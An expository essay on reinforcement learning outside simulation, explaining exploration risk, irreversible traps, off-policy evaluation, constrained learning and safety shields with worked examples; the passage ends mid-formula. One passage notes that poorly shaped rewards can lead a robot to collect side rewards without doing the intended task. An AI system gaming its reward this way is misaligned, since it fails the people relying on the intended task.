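# Exploration, reward shaping and off-policy data as obstacles to reliable reinforcement learning

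## Reinforcement learning and what it loses outside simulation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards how to act, without being shown the right action. It tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring a higher total reward. In their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore defined the field by this trial and error in a dynamic environment.

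Reinforcement learning has had much of its success in games and simulators, where an error wastes only computing time. Engineers who want a system to learn with real robots, patients, website users or power plants face three obstacles: an unfamiliar action can do damage, a reward added to speed up learning can change what the system learns to do, and data from another controller can mislead the learner.

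### The decision problem

Researchers model a task such as a robot carrying a full cup from a door to a table as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The states s describe the situation, including the robot's position and speed and the tilt of the cup. The actions a are the moves the robot can make. The transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) give the chance of each next state s′, and the reward r(s,a) scores each step. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything needed to predict what comes next. Real systems often violate this assumption, for example when the robot's camera cannot see a raised corner of a rug.

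A policy, written π(a|s), is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the robot earns 10 for setting the cup on the table and 0 for everything else, a spill ends the attempt, and γ is 0.9. Two routes lead from the door. The short one takes three steps and crosses a rug, where the robot trips and spills in three attempts out of ten. A successful crossing returns 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The longer route avoids the rug, takes five steps and returns 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56.

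Value functions provide a way to compare the two routes. Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards; V^π(s) is the expected return from s when π chooses the first action too. At the door, Q is 0.7 × 8.1 = 5.67 for the rug and 6.56 for the way round. A policy that chooses each route with equal probability has a V of 6.12 there, and the optimal policy, which always goes round, has 6.56. Calculating these values requires knowing that crossing the rug causes a spill three times in ten, and a robot that starts without that knowledge has to learn it by crossing the rug and spilling some coffee.

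### Learning from experience

Q-learning keeps a table or a neural network of estimated Q values and corrects an entry after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose the estimate for going round is 4, the first step earns no reward, and the best estimate at the next spot is 7. The target is then 0 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and with α = 0.5 the estimate moves halfway to the target, reaching 5.15. Using an estimate in the target is called bootstrapping. It lets the robot learn before a run ends, but an error in one estimate can spread to others.

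Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and J(θ) for its expected return, the direction of steepest improvement is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q^π(sₜ,aₜ) ∇ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where the expectation E averages over runs of the current policy. The gradient of the logarithm points towards parameters that make the action more likely, and Q sets the strength of the push. Averaged over many runs, the probability of going round rises at the rug's expense.

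The two formulas differ in what data they can use. The policy gradient is on-policy, meaning it needs runs from the policy it is improving. After each change to θ, the old runs no longer come from the current policy. Q-learning is off-policy. Its target uses the best next action regardless of what the robot did next, so it can learn from any recorded step. Murphy (2024), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, compares it with SARSA, a similar on-policy method whose target uses the action that the policy actually takes next.

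Off-policy learning matters most where data is hard to collect. Tirumala and colleagues (2026) note in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* that methods which keep and reuse old data often need about a tenth as much data as methods that don't. Offline reinforcement learning is the extreme case, in which the learner has a fixed dataset and no further interaction. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes it as the natural choice where interaction is undesirable or impractical, and identifies the mismatch between the data and the learned policy as its key difficulty.

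One correction for that mismatch is the importance ratio. Call the policy that collected the data the behaviour policy, μ, and the policy under study the target policy, π. The ratio is

ρ = π(a|s) / μ(a|s)

Suppose the robot crossed the rug in 80% of logged runs, but the target policy would cross it in only 10%. Each logged rug crossing then counts 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 times, and each trip round counts 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times. The reweighted average return is 6.47, which equals the value of the target policy. If the policies make a new choice at several steps, the ratios multiply, so a run with three choices weighted at 4.5 counts about 91 times. If the behaviour policy never went round, reweighting cannot help because the log contains no trips round.

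### What the simulator supplied

The racing game Gran Turismo shows reinforcement learning under the best conditions. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* how a learned policy beat champion human drivers there. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation, and it did no further learning during the races. In a simulator of this quality, mistakes do no harm, the policy can start again after each one, the amount of data is limited only by computing power, and the designers can change the reward before the next attempt.

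Outside simulation, a badly controlled machine can wreck itself or its surroundings. Gazi and colleagues add that when the system interacts with people, the risks include harming, burdening or losing the user. Someone who receives poorly timed health prompts may delete the app, which also stops the learning.

Outside simulation, a person may have to reset a machine by hand before each new trial, and a patient cannot be reset at all. In experiments by As and colleagues, a person repositioned a robot arm and a small race car after every 250 steps, and a four-legged robot after every 1,000.

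Outside simulation, data can be collected only in real time. In simulation, As and colleagues trained 8,192 copies of the four-legged robot at once, while the physical robot had to walk in real time. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, describe even slower cases, with hours between decisions in some industrial plants and months in some medical and advertising systems. There is also often only one plant to collect data from.

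The reward also becomes harder to change outside simulation. According to Gazi and colleagues, researchers running clinical trials often have to specify every component of the learning algorithm in advance, and a change during the trial would invalidate the results. A team that discovers a flaw in its reward halfway through would have to finish the trial with the flawed reward or start again.

A common practice in robotics is to train a policy in a simulator and then deploy it, which works to the extent that the simulator is accurate. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the discrepancies between simulation and reality into four kinds: what the system observes, what its actions do, how the world moves from state to state, and what the reward measures. Several of these appeared in experiments by As and colleagues. Their robot arm found the cube but often failed to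 lift it, largely because the simulator did not model the contact between gripper and cube. Their car parked correctly in simulation but overshot on the real floor. Further training on the hardware fixed much of this, and the arm reached an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes, including resets. However, across more than 100 training runs on three machines, the usual default settings could make a good policy worse, and people still had to handle resets and safety.

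### The nine challenges and their benchmark

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine real-world conditions that research settings leave out. Four of them concern exploration, reward shaping or off-policy data.

| Challenge | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Learning on a live system from few samples | Exploration |
| Delays in sensors, actuators or rewards | None directly, though late rewards tempt designers to add earlier ones |
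| Large state and action spaces | None |
| Constraints that the system should never or rarely break | Exploration |
| Hidden or changing conditions | None |
| Several objectives, or a poorly specified reward | Reward shaping |
| Actions due within a tight time limit | None |
| Training from the fixed logs of another policy | Off-policy data |
| Policies that operators can understand | None |

The remaining five are engineering conditions that make the others worse. With a larger set of actions, for instance, more go untried and more are missing from the logs.

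Dulac-Arnold and colleagues then built simulated versions of every challenge except the last and measured how each affected two of the strongest algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO. D4PG trains a critic network to estimate Q and an actor network to choose actions with high estimated Q. DMPO alternates between reweighting sampled actions by their value and fitting the policy to the reweighted actions. The tasks were to swing up a pole on a moving cart and to make a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. Each algorithm had 30,000 episodes per task and five runs from different random seeds, and the score was the mean return over the last 100 episodes.

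The combined test applied delays, noise, failing sensors, repeated actions, irrelevant inputs and altered physics together. At the easy level, actions and observations arrived three steps late and rewards ten steps late, and a sensor stuck or dropped out with a probability of 1%, for a single step. At the hard level, actions and observations arrived nine steps late and rewards forty steps late, and sensors failed with a probability of 10%, for ten steps at a time. The scores below list D4PG first, then DMPO.

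| Task | Undisturbed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 860 / 859 | 482 / 464 | 175 / 156 | 108 / 138 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 / 978 | 514 / 474 | 75 / 65 | 60 / 63 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 / 998 | 788 / 568 | 268 / 180 | 281 / 145 |
| Humanoid | 934 / 788 | 103 / 1.3 | 1.3 / 1.3 | 1.3 / 1.4 |

At the easy level, each disturbance alone left performance close to the optimum. Combined, they lowered D4PG's score by about a fifth on the four-legged robot and by nearly nine tenths on the humanoid. The differences between the two algorithms are weaker evidence, because standard deviations were as high as 211.

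Results were worse in the offline test. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recorded data on the four undisturbed tasks from partly trained policies, at about 75% of final performance. D4PG learned nothing useful from this data on any of the tasks. Critic regularized regression, an algorithm designed for fixed data, imitates logged actions only where they look better than average. It reached a decent level on the walker and the four-legged robot but failed on the other two tasks.

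These results date from 2020–21. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2021) published the peer-reviewed version, *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, with the same combined scores, and described their learners as naive baselines not designed for such conditions. The hardware results of As and colleagues show the progress since made through careful use of a standard algorithm. The list of challenges is less dated. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), a study of one deployment in a research factory, reports trouble with reward weighting, delayed rewards and dependence on a simulator. It describes learning on the live plant as feasible only with safe exploration and efficient use of data.

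### Three demands of reliability

A final score doesn't show how much reward an algorithm lost while learning. On three of the four undisturbed tasks, D4PG and DMPO finished within six points of each other, yet DMPO had almost ten times the regret. Regret usually means the reward lost over the whole of learning compared with always acting optimally. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured only the reward lost before convergence, compared with the best final policy that either algorithm reached. The combined test also omitted safety constraints and competing objectives. When the researchers added a reward for respecting constraints in a separate test, violations fell, but weighting that reward too heavily quickly ruined performance on the task.

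Reliability requires that training cause limited harm, that the deployed policy do the intended task, and that its performance be knowable before deployment. A system can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the other two. A robot trained to deliver coffee fails only the first if it breaks forty cups during training but then delivers without error. It fails only the second if it learns to hold the cup level and never leave the door, since it harms nothing and testing may allow its behaviour to be predicted exactly. It fails only the third if it learns safely from logs and carries the cup well, but its owners cannot confirm this without deploying it.

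Exploration may exceed the limit on harm because the learner cannot discover what an action does unless someone tries it. On a live system, the trial may break something, hurt someone or drive a user away.

Reward shaping can lead a robot to learn something other than the intended task. A robot rewarded only for delivering a cup to a table may wander for a long time without earning any reward, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. Unless these take a restricted form called potential-based shaping, the robot may earn more by collecting them than by delivering the cup.

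The main problem with off-policy data is that it makes it harder to know before deployment how well a policy will work, because logs contain little information about actions that the behaviour policy rarely took. The learner has to guess the value of those actions, and with bootstrapping, errors in the guesses can compound until the estimates diverge.

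## Why learning by trial is costly and sometimes irreversible

A learner that has to discover what its actions do must sometimes explore, which means taking an action that doesn't look best in order to gain information. When it exploits, it takes the action it currently estimates to be best. It can't do both in the same step, so it has to trade them off. Exploring may cause a small, temporary problem, such as a spilled cup of coffee, or permanent damage, such as when a robot falls down a stairwell.

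### The two-armed bandit

The simplest model of this trade-off is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from the slot machine. Suppose a learner can pull one of two arms. Arm A pays 1 with probability 0.5 and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.6; otherwise they pay nothing. The learner starts without these probabilities, and its pulls don't change them. After T pulls, the regret is

R(T) = 0.6T − E[total reward] = 0.1 × E[number of pulls of A]

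Suppose arm A succeeds with probability 0.5 and arm B with probability 0.6. A learner that pulls each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average can settle permanently on the worse arm. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, A succeeds on its first pull and B fails. B's average is then 0 and A's always stays above 0, so the learner never pulls B again. Over a million pulls, it gets about 100,000 fewer successes than it would by always pulling B.

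ε-greedy selection avoids this by adding random trials. With probability 1 − ε the learner pulls the arm with the better average, and with probability ε it picks an arm at random. If ε is 0.1, about 100,000 of a million pulls are random. Half of those go to A, and each costs 0.1 of a success on average, so the learner loses about 5,000 successes. The loss keeps growing at the same rate because the learner goes on testing A long after the data have settled the question.

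In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved how slowly regret can grow. Their result covers every learner whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the arms pay. In the long run, such a learner's regret on these two arms is at least about

(0.1 / D) × ln T, where D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

D measures how much evidence an average pull of A gives that A succeeds less often than B. For a million pulls, the bound is about 68 lost successes, which corresponds to about 680 pulls of A, compared with 50,000 under ε-greedy. The bound is asymptotic, so 68 indicates the scale of the loss at a million pulls but isn't a strict minimum.

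Upper confidence bound methods come much closer to this by testing an arm only while its value is uncertain. A common version gives each arm the score

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t counts all pulls so far and n counts the pulls of that arm. The learner pulls the arm with the higher score. Suppose that after 100 pulls it has tried B 80 times, with an average of 0.6, and A 20 times, with an average of 0.5. B scores 0.6 + 0.34 = 0.94 and A scores 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the learner tries A next. Each further pull of A shrinks its bonus. Since ln t grows slowly, the learner returns to A more and more rarely, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

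Thompson sampling achieves a similar effect by sampling at random. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's success rate, draws one value from each distribution, pulls the arm with the higher draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the result. Suppose it began with every success rate equally likely and has since seen four successes in six pulls of B and one in three pulls of A. Its distributions then have means of 0.625 for B and 0.4 for A. If it draws 0.58 for B and 0.63 for A, it pulls A. If A fails, A's mean drops to 0.33 and a high draw becomes less likely. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) explains that in a problem with many states, the learner draws a complete model of its environment and acts optimally for that model for a while before drawing another.

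### When reward is rare

In the bandit, every pull gives the learner information about reward. But suppose a robot must choose correctly between left and right at 20 junctions in a row. It is rewarded only at the exit, and a wrong turn sends it back to the start. Until it first reaches the exit, all its value estimates are zero, so an ε-greedy robot has no reason to prefer either turn and chooses at random. Its chance of success on each attempt is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

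A robot that records which turns it has tried does far better. On each attempt it repeats the turns that worked, and at the first unfamiliar junction it tries a new one. Each failure rules out one wrong turn, so it reaches the exit by the 21st attempt at the latest. This works only if the robot can recognise the junctions and each turn always has the same result.

Novelty bonuses add reward for actions the learner has rarely tried. A typical bonus is β/√N(s,a), where N counts how often the learner has taken action a in state s and β sets the bonus's strength. The R-MAX algorithm, which Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) use in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, adds the largest possible reward to every transition the learner doesn't yet know well. The learner then plans a whole route towards the unfamiliar transition, whereas ε-greedy would have to find every step by chance.

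Counting how often a robot has seen each observation doesn't work when the robot sees through a camera, because no two images are identical. Designers can instead use prediction error, giving the robot a bonus when it wrongly predicts its next observation. This method fails when the robot encounters a television showing random static. The robot can never predict the next frame, so the bonus never fades and the robot may stay in front of the screen.

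Some of the agents that Cohen and colleagues review avoid the problem by seeking information gain, the amount an observation is expected to change the agent's probabilities for different models of the world. Once an agent has concluded that a coin is fair, it still can't predict each toss, but the result changes none of those probabilities, so the expected gain is zero. The calculation requires a probability for every model under consideration, which is impractical for most large problems.

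### Regret and harm

When a junction sends the robot back to the start, the robot loses one attempt. Suppose instead that a machine has ten actions and one of them destroys it. The learner uses ε-greedy selection with ε = 0.1 and picks the destructive action only when exploring. Each step then has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 chance of destroying the machine. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 500 is below 1%.

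Reducing ε over time gives only limited protection. If ε is 1/t at step t, the machine has about a 24% chance of surviving a million steps, and that chance keeps falling towards zero because the expected number of exploratory steps grows without limit. If ε is 1/t², the machine has an 84% chance of surviving forever, but it explores only about 1.6 times on average, which is too few to try ten actions.

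A good regret guarantee doesn't rule out irreversible damage. It usually means that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step goes to zero. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) distinguishes the average chance of catastrophe from the total chance. Suppose a learner takes 1,000 risky steps in a million, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. Its average risk is one in 100,000 per step, but its chance of surviving all of them is about one in 23,000.

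Some definitions of regret leave out irreversible damage. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) discusses traps, which are states where the learner loses reward forever whatever it does next. One common measure of regret divides learning into episodes and compares the learner in each episode with the best policy from that point on. Once the learner has fallen into a trap, later episodes don't count the lost reward as regret, because even the best policy from there could not recover it. According to Kosoy, algorithms that achieve low regret of this kind in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

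Upper confidence bounds favour an uncertain action because it might turn out well, a strategy known as optimism. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that optimism relies on a related assumption, that later gains will make up for early mistakes. This holds in the bandit above, where a bad pull loses 0.1 on average, but not for a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards.

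### States that the learner cannot leave

Researchers usually exclude traps by assuming ergodicity, which means that every state can be reached from every other state under some policy. A learner in an ergodic environment can recover from any mistake, given enough time. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that researchers present this assumption as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in practice. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot fly back to its launch pad. Gazi and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a health app can no longer reach users who delete it after badly timed prompts.

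Moldovan and Abbeel replace ergodicity with a requirement that the learner preserve its way home with a chosen probability δ. Suppose someone recalls the helicopter at a random time T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

P(return home after following the exploration policy until T) ≥ δ

With δ = 0.9, the helicopter must have at least a 90% chance of getting home. This probability averages over both the random outcomes of each flight and the learner's uncertainty about how the world works.

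Moldovan and Abbeel show by example that a list of safe states, though simpler, isn't enough, because whether an action is safe can depend on what the policy does afterwards. In their example, two policies start with the same action from the same state. One keeps an 80% chance of returning, while the other goes on to repeat a different action until it is certain to end in a trap.

The definition also requires a single return policy that works across the possible maps with probability δ. Suppose the only return route runs north on one possible map and west on another, and each map has a probability of one half. An explorer that can't tell the maps apart doesn't know which way to go, even though a route home certainly exists.

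Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. This condition guarantees the required safety but sometimes rejects safe moves.

The method was tested on a simulated Mars rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area for 15,000 steps. Its score was the reduction in the entropy of its height map, which measures how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed.

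| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even under the strictest constraint in the table, the rover learned more than twice as much. Moldovan and Abbeel give one figure per setting on one stretch of terrain, so the exact ratios are weak evidence. The rover also started with a satellite height map accurate to about a quarter of a metre. Without it, the rover would have had much less basis for judging which slopes it could climb back up.

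### The two-world argument

Some prior information of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step in a familiar room that has one unopened door. In one possible world, the door leads to a room where the robot earns 1 per step forever. In the other, it leads to a stairwell where the robot falls and earns nothing from then on. The two worlds are otherwise identical. The argument has four premises:

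1. Until the robot goes through the door, it makes the same observations in both worlds.
2. Its choices depend only on its observations and on random draws. It therefore has the same probability p of ever going through the door in both worlds.
3. It cannot come back.
4. It has no other information about which world it is in.

In the stairwell world, the best policy stays in the familiar room, and the robot's long-run loss is 0.5p per step. In the other world, the best policy goes through the door, and the loss is 0.5(1 − p). The two losses add up to 0.5, so at least one is 0.25 or more. A robot that never opens the door is safe in the stairwell world but loses 0.5 per step in the other. More time doesn't help, because the robot can only find out which world it is in by going through the door.

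Kosoy describes two environments, each with the same two actions. In the first, one action gives a reward of 1 forever and the other leads to a trap. In the second, the actions swap roles. Every learner has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of these environments. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

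Cohen and colleagues prove a broader result about agents whose performance approaches the best still attainable in every environment that a computer program could describe. Suppose such an agent has tried some course of action n times and then gives it up. One possible environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but would give the maximum reward forever after the next try. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to try again, and the same reasoning applies after each further try.

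An agent that keeps trying everything eventually tries things that could destroy it. If each such attempt has at least probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. The agent avoids destruction only if it loses the ability to cause it, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. Their proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever.

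One can object that no sensible designer would demand optimality in every computable environment. An agent that rules out some environments from the start avoids the conclusion, and Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for an agent to stop exploring. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to that step never coming.

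At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the action never produces a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying the action. If the action starts to produce rewards at step 150, the agent never detects the change. The designer's choice of initial probabilities determines when the agent stops.

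The robot at the door faces a similar calculation. Let q be the probability it assigns to the door leading to the better room. The long-run value per step is then q for going through and 0.5 for staying. The robot should go through only if q exceeds 0.5, but nothing it has seen in the familiar room determines q.

A badly chosen initial probability can lead to very large losses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bandit whose arms gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In a "risky" world, the arm with the higher probability sometimes also caused a loss of 1,000. The world was risky in 99% of cases. Thompson sampling had a catastrophe rate of 0.075 when its initial probability of a risky world was 0.99, and 0.645 when that probability was 0.01. The dangerous arm's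 ordinary rewards did not reveal the risk, so the learner had little evidence for revising its estimate before the first large loss.

Aryal and colleagues also tested an agent that did not assign a probability to the risky world and instead chose the action with the best worst-case value. Its catastrophe rate was 0.040, but when 99% of worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, compared with 1.6 for Thompson sampling with the correct prior. The study is a small proof of concept, and the cautious agent also had prior knowledge, because its designers had included the trap among the possibilities.

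### Warning signs, small steps and similarity

The two-world argument may seem too strong, because people learn to ski and to fly helicopters, usually without dying. One reply is that danger often comes with warning signs. The argument depends on both worlds looking alike from the familiar room, but a robot might detect a draught from the stairwell.

The robot can use the draught only if it already associates draughts with stairwells. Otherwise, it has to consider two further worlds in which a draught comes from the better room, and it faces the original choice again. It could learn the association by falling, but it has to avoid falling. Near misses are also of limited use. Plaut and colleagues accept that a learner may sometimes detect a close call, but think it unrealistic that it would observe the exact probability of catastrophe.

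Another way to reduce the risk is to approach danger gradually. In an example from Moldovan and Abbeel, a novice helicopter pilot lifts the helicopter slightly, sets it down again, and stays low enough to land safely by switching off the engine. This works because the pilot knows that short falls do little damage and higher falls do more.

Exploring in small steps is reliably safe only if we know how much each step can change the outcome. Suppose a motor runs at 80 degrees at speed 50 and fails at 100 degrees. If each unit of speed adds at most 2 degrees, every speed below 60 is safe. If each unit can add 5 degrees, the motor could reach 130 degrees at speed 60. Measurements below speed 50 can't show which limit holds above it, because the motor might start to resonate at 55. The limit on how fast temperature can rise has to come from physics or from experience with other motors.

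Algorithms that explore gradually also rely on the designer's assumptions. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) introduces SafeMDP, which starts from a set of states known to be safe and expands it cautiously. SafeMDP uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unmeasured values from nearby measurements. The designer supplies both the starting set and the assumption that nearby states have related values.

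*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes where such expansion stops. The learner starts with a rough model of its environment and works out the region where it can be sure of staying safe. Data from that region improve the model, and the improved model enlarges the region, until neither improves the other further. The final region may be smaller than the truly safe one, and the learner can safely go beyond it only with additional assumptions about continuity.

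The most general way to limit harmful trials is to judge unfamiliar actions from familiar ones, since similar situations have similar consequences. Liaw and Plaut study a learner that receives an input x and either does nothing, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward that is at most 1 and has no lower limit. They assume that acting is beneficial at x = 0, the most familiar input, and that the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs.

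The learner can face two worlds that it cannot tell apart. In the good world, acting always earns 1. In the bad world, it earns 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the familiar input. Suppose there are T rounds and every input is at distance T. A learner that acts even once loses LT − 1 in the bad world, while one that never acts gives up T in the good world. Both losses grow in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero.

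Liaw and Plaut do give an algorithm that succeeds when the distribution of inputs stays fixed as T grows. It acts only within a distance of ln T from the familiar input, and stops acting in any part of that region where the data show that acting is harmful. The algorithm must be given the value of L, and doing nothing must be known to be always safe. Its guarantee also weakens quickly as more numbers are needed to describe an input. Ignoring logarithmic factors and very distant inputs, regret grows as T to the power 2/3 with one number and T to the power 11/12 with ten.

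A learner needs some knowledge to judge which states are similar. Plaut and colleagues compare spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which would normally carry almost the same cancer risk. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the learner would need a measure of similarity that treats the two spots as different, because size alone would mislead it. Their learner starts with no model of its environment, but it can tell how close a new state is to earlier ones and can ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar states.

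Kosoy doesn't consider prior knowledge a demanding assumption, because people already have it for any task they can perform. The difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. Designers can specify it formally, or a person can supply it during learning. Kosoy finds the second option especially attractive because much human knowledge is intuitive and hard to formalise.

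## Methods for exploring without causing harm

The two-world argument shows that a learner cannot explore safely without some prior knowledge. Methods for safe exploration differ mainly in how much of this knowledge their designers must supply. A designer who can only measure harm after it happens can limit the average amount of harm. Preventing harm requires more knowledge, such as a rule that identifies dangerous actions, a region where the learner can safely start, or a cautious policy to fall back on.

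### A budget for harm

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s,a) and a budget d to the ordinary decision problem. The cost measures harm, for example 1 for each collision. The learner has to

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ d

Suppose a robot can cross a workshop by two routes. The fast route gives a reward of 10 and causes 0.3 collisions per run on average, while the slow route gives a reward of 6 and causes none. The robot may cause at most 0.1 collisions per run on average. Ignoring discounting, the best policy within this limit takes the fast route in one run out of three, which gives an average reward of 7.33 and 0.1 collisions per run.

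Many algorithms look for such a policy by putting a price on cost. The price is called a Lagrange multiplier, written η, and the learner maximises reward minus η times cost. After each batch of runs, the algorithm adjusts the price:

η ← max(0, η + α × (average cost − d))

Here α sets the size of each adjustment to the penalty weight η, which rises while the robot is over budget and falls while it is under. In the workshop, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.3η and the slow one 6, so the fast route has the higher value until η reaches about 13.3.

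If the penalty per collision starts at 0, α is 1 and the algorithm updates after every run, the penalty rises by 0.2 per run on average and reaches 13.3 after about 67 runs. The robot has about 20 collisions in those runs, while the budget allows about 7. The penalty then fluctuates around 13.3, the robot takes the fast route in about a third of its runs, and the average number of collisions per run matches the budget.

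A limit on average cost therefore permits violations during training, because the algorithm raises the penalty only after the robot has exceeded the limit. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that many algorithms for these problems ensure safety only once they have converged. Even then, a single run can exceed the limit, because the limit applies only to the average. Such violations may be acceptable if the robot dents a bumper, but not if it falls down a stairwell.

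A larger step size α shortens the harmful early phase, but the penalty weight may then overshoot. With few updates, the starting weight also matters a great deal. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a method for training robot arms to handle objects among obstacles, with α = 0.05 and only 20 to 100 updates. On one task, the arm succeeded without a collision in 38% of attempts when the weight started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2, and 26% at 0.6.

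In 2019, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei of OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing such algorithms. In its PointGoal tasks, a robot earns reward for approaching a goal and incurs costs for hitting vases or entering hazard zones. The algorithms they compared included constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and three colleagues had published in 2017. It estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then makes the change it predicts will earn the most reward while keeping cost within the limit.

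Constrained policy optimisation exceeded the cost limit on most Safety Gym tasks because its estimates were too inaccurate. The simpler Lagrangian methods generally ended close to the limit, though with less reward than learners that ignored cost. Researchers now use Safety Gym mainly as a test bed, with Lagrangian methods as a baseline for algorithms that aim to stay safe throughout training.

### Blocking dangerous actions

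A shield, or safety filter, checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any that it classifies as dangerous. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, describe a simple version. The designer writes a rule that says for every state which actions are permitted. If the learner proposes a forbidden action a, the shield executes the nearest permitted one:

a_exec = the permitted a′ that minimises ‖a′ − a‖²

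If the rule limits an arm to 0.3 metres per second near a person and the learner proposes 0.8, the arm moves at 0.3.

The learner's value estimates must also account for the shield. Suppose a step earns no reward and leads to a state where a forbidden action has an estimated value of 10 and the best permitted action has an estimated value of 6. With γ = 0.9, ordinary Q-learning would use a target of 9, even though the shield would block the forbidden action. Cai and colleagues take the maximum over permitted actions only, which gives a target of 5.4. They prove that repeating these updates converges to the best values attainable under the rule.

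The proof takes the rule as given. Cai and colleagues tested their method on 26 Atari games, where it scored 45% higher than earlier methods that combine logged and new data. But Atari games have explicit rules, and mistakes in them do no physical damage, so the scores provide little evidence about whether an engineer could write a complete rule for a robot in a kitchen.

A shield's rules are hard to write because danger can build up over several steps. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can slow down by 5 metres per second every second needs 10 metres to stop, so the shield has to start braking at least 10 metres from a wall. If the floor is wet and the brakes are half as effective, the car needs 20 metres. A shield designed for the dry floor would let it hit the wall at about 7 metres per second.

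Engineers have standard ways to determine when a shield must intervene. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the set of states from which the machine can still avoid danger. Control barrier functions assign each state a safety score and prevent the machine from taking actions that lower the score too quickly. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) points out that both require an accurate model of the machine and its surroundings, which makes them hard to adapt to unfamiliar places.

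Shields can also prevent a robot from doing its job. *SafeDojo* reports a test of AEGIS, a shield based on control barrier functions, with a simulated robot arm. The arm completed 52% of its tasks without the shield and 32% with it. The share of all tasks completed without a collision also fell, from 39% to 28.5%. Among completed tasks, the share that involved a collision fell from about a quarter to just over a tenth, so the shield did make those tasks safer. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method.

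### Mapping the danger from a safe start

If the designer doesn't know where the hazards are, the learner can map them outwards from a safe region, as SafeMDP does. Its Gaussian process gives each state a predicted hazard level μ and a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation is small near states that the learner has measured and grows with distance from them. The learner treats a state as safe if

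μ + βσ ≤ the hazard limit

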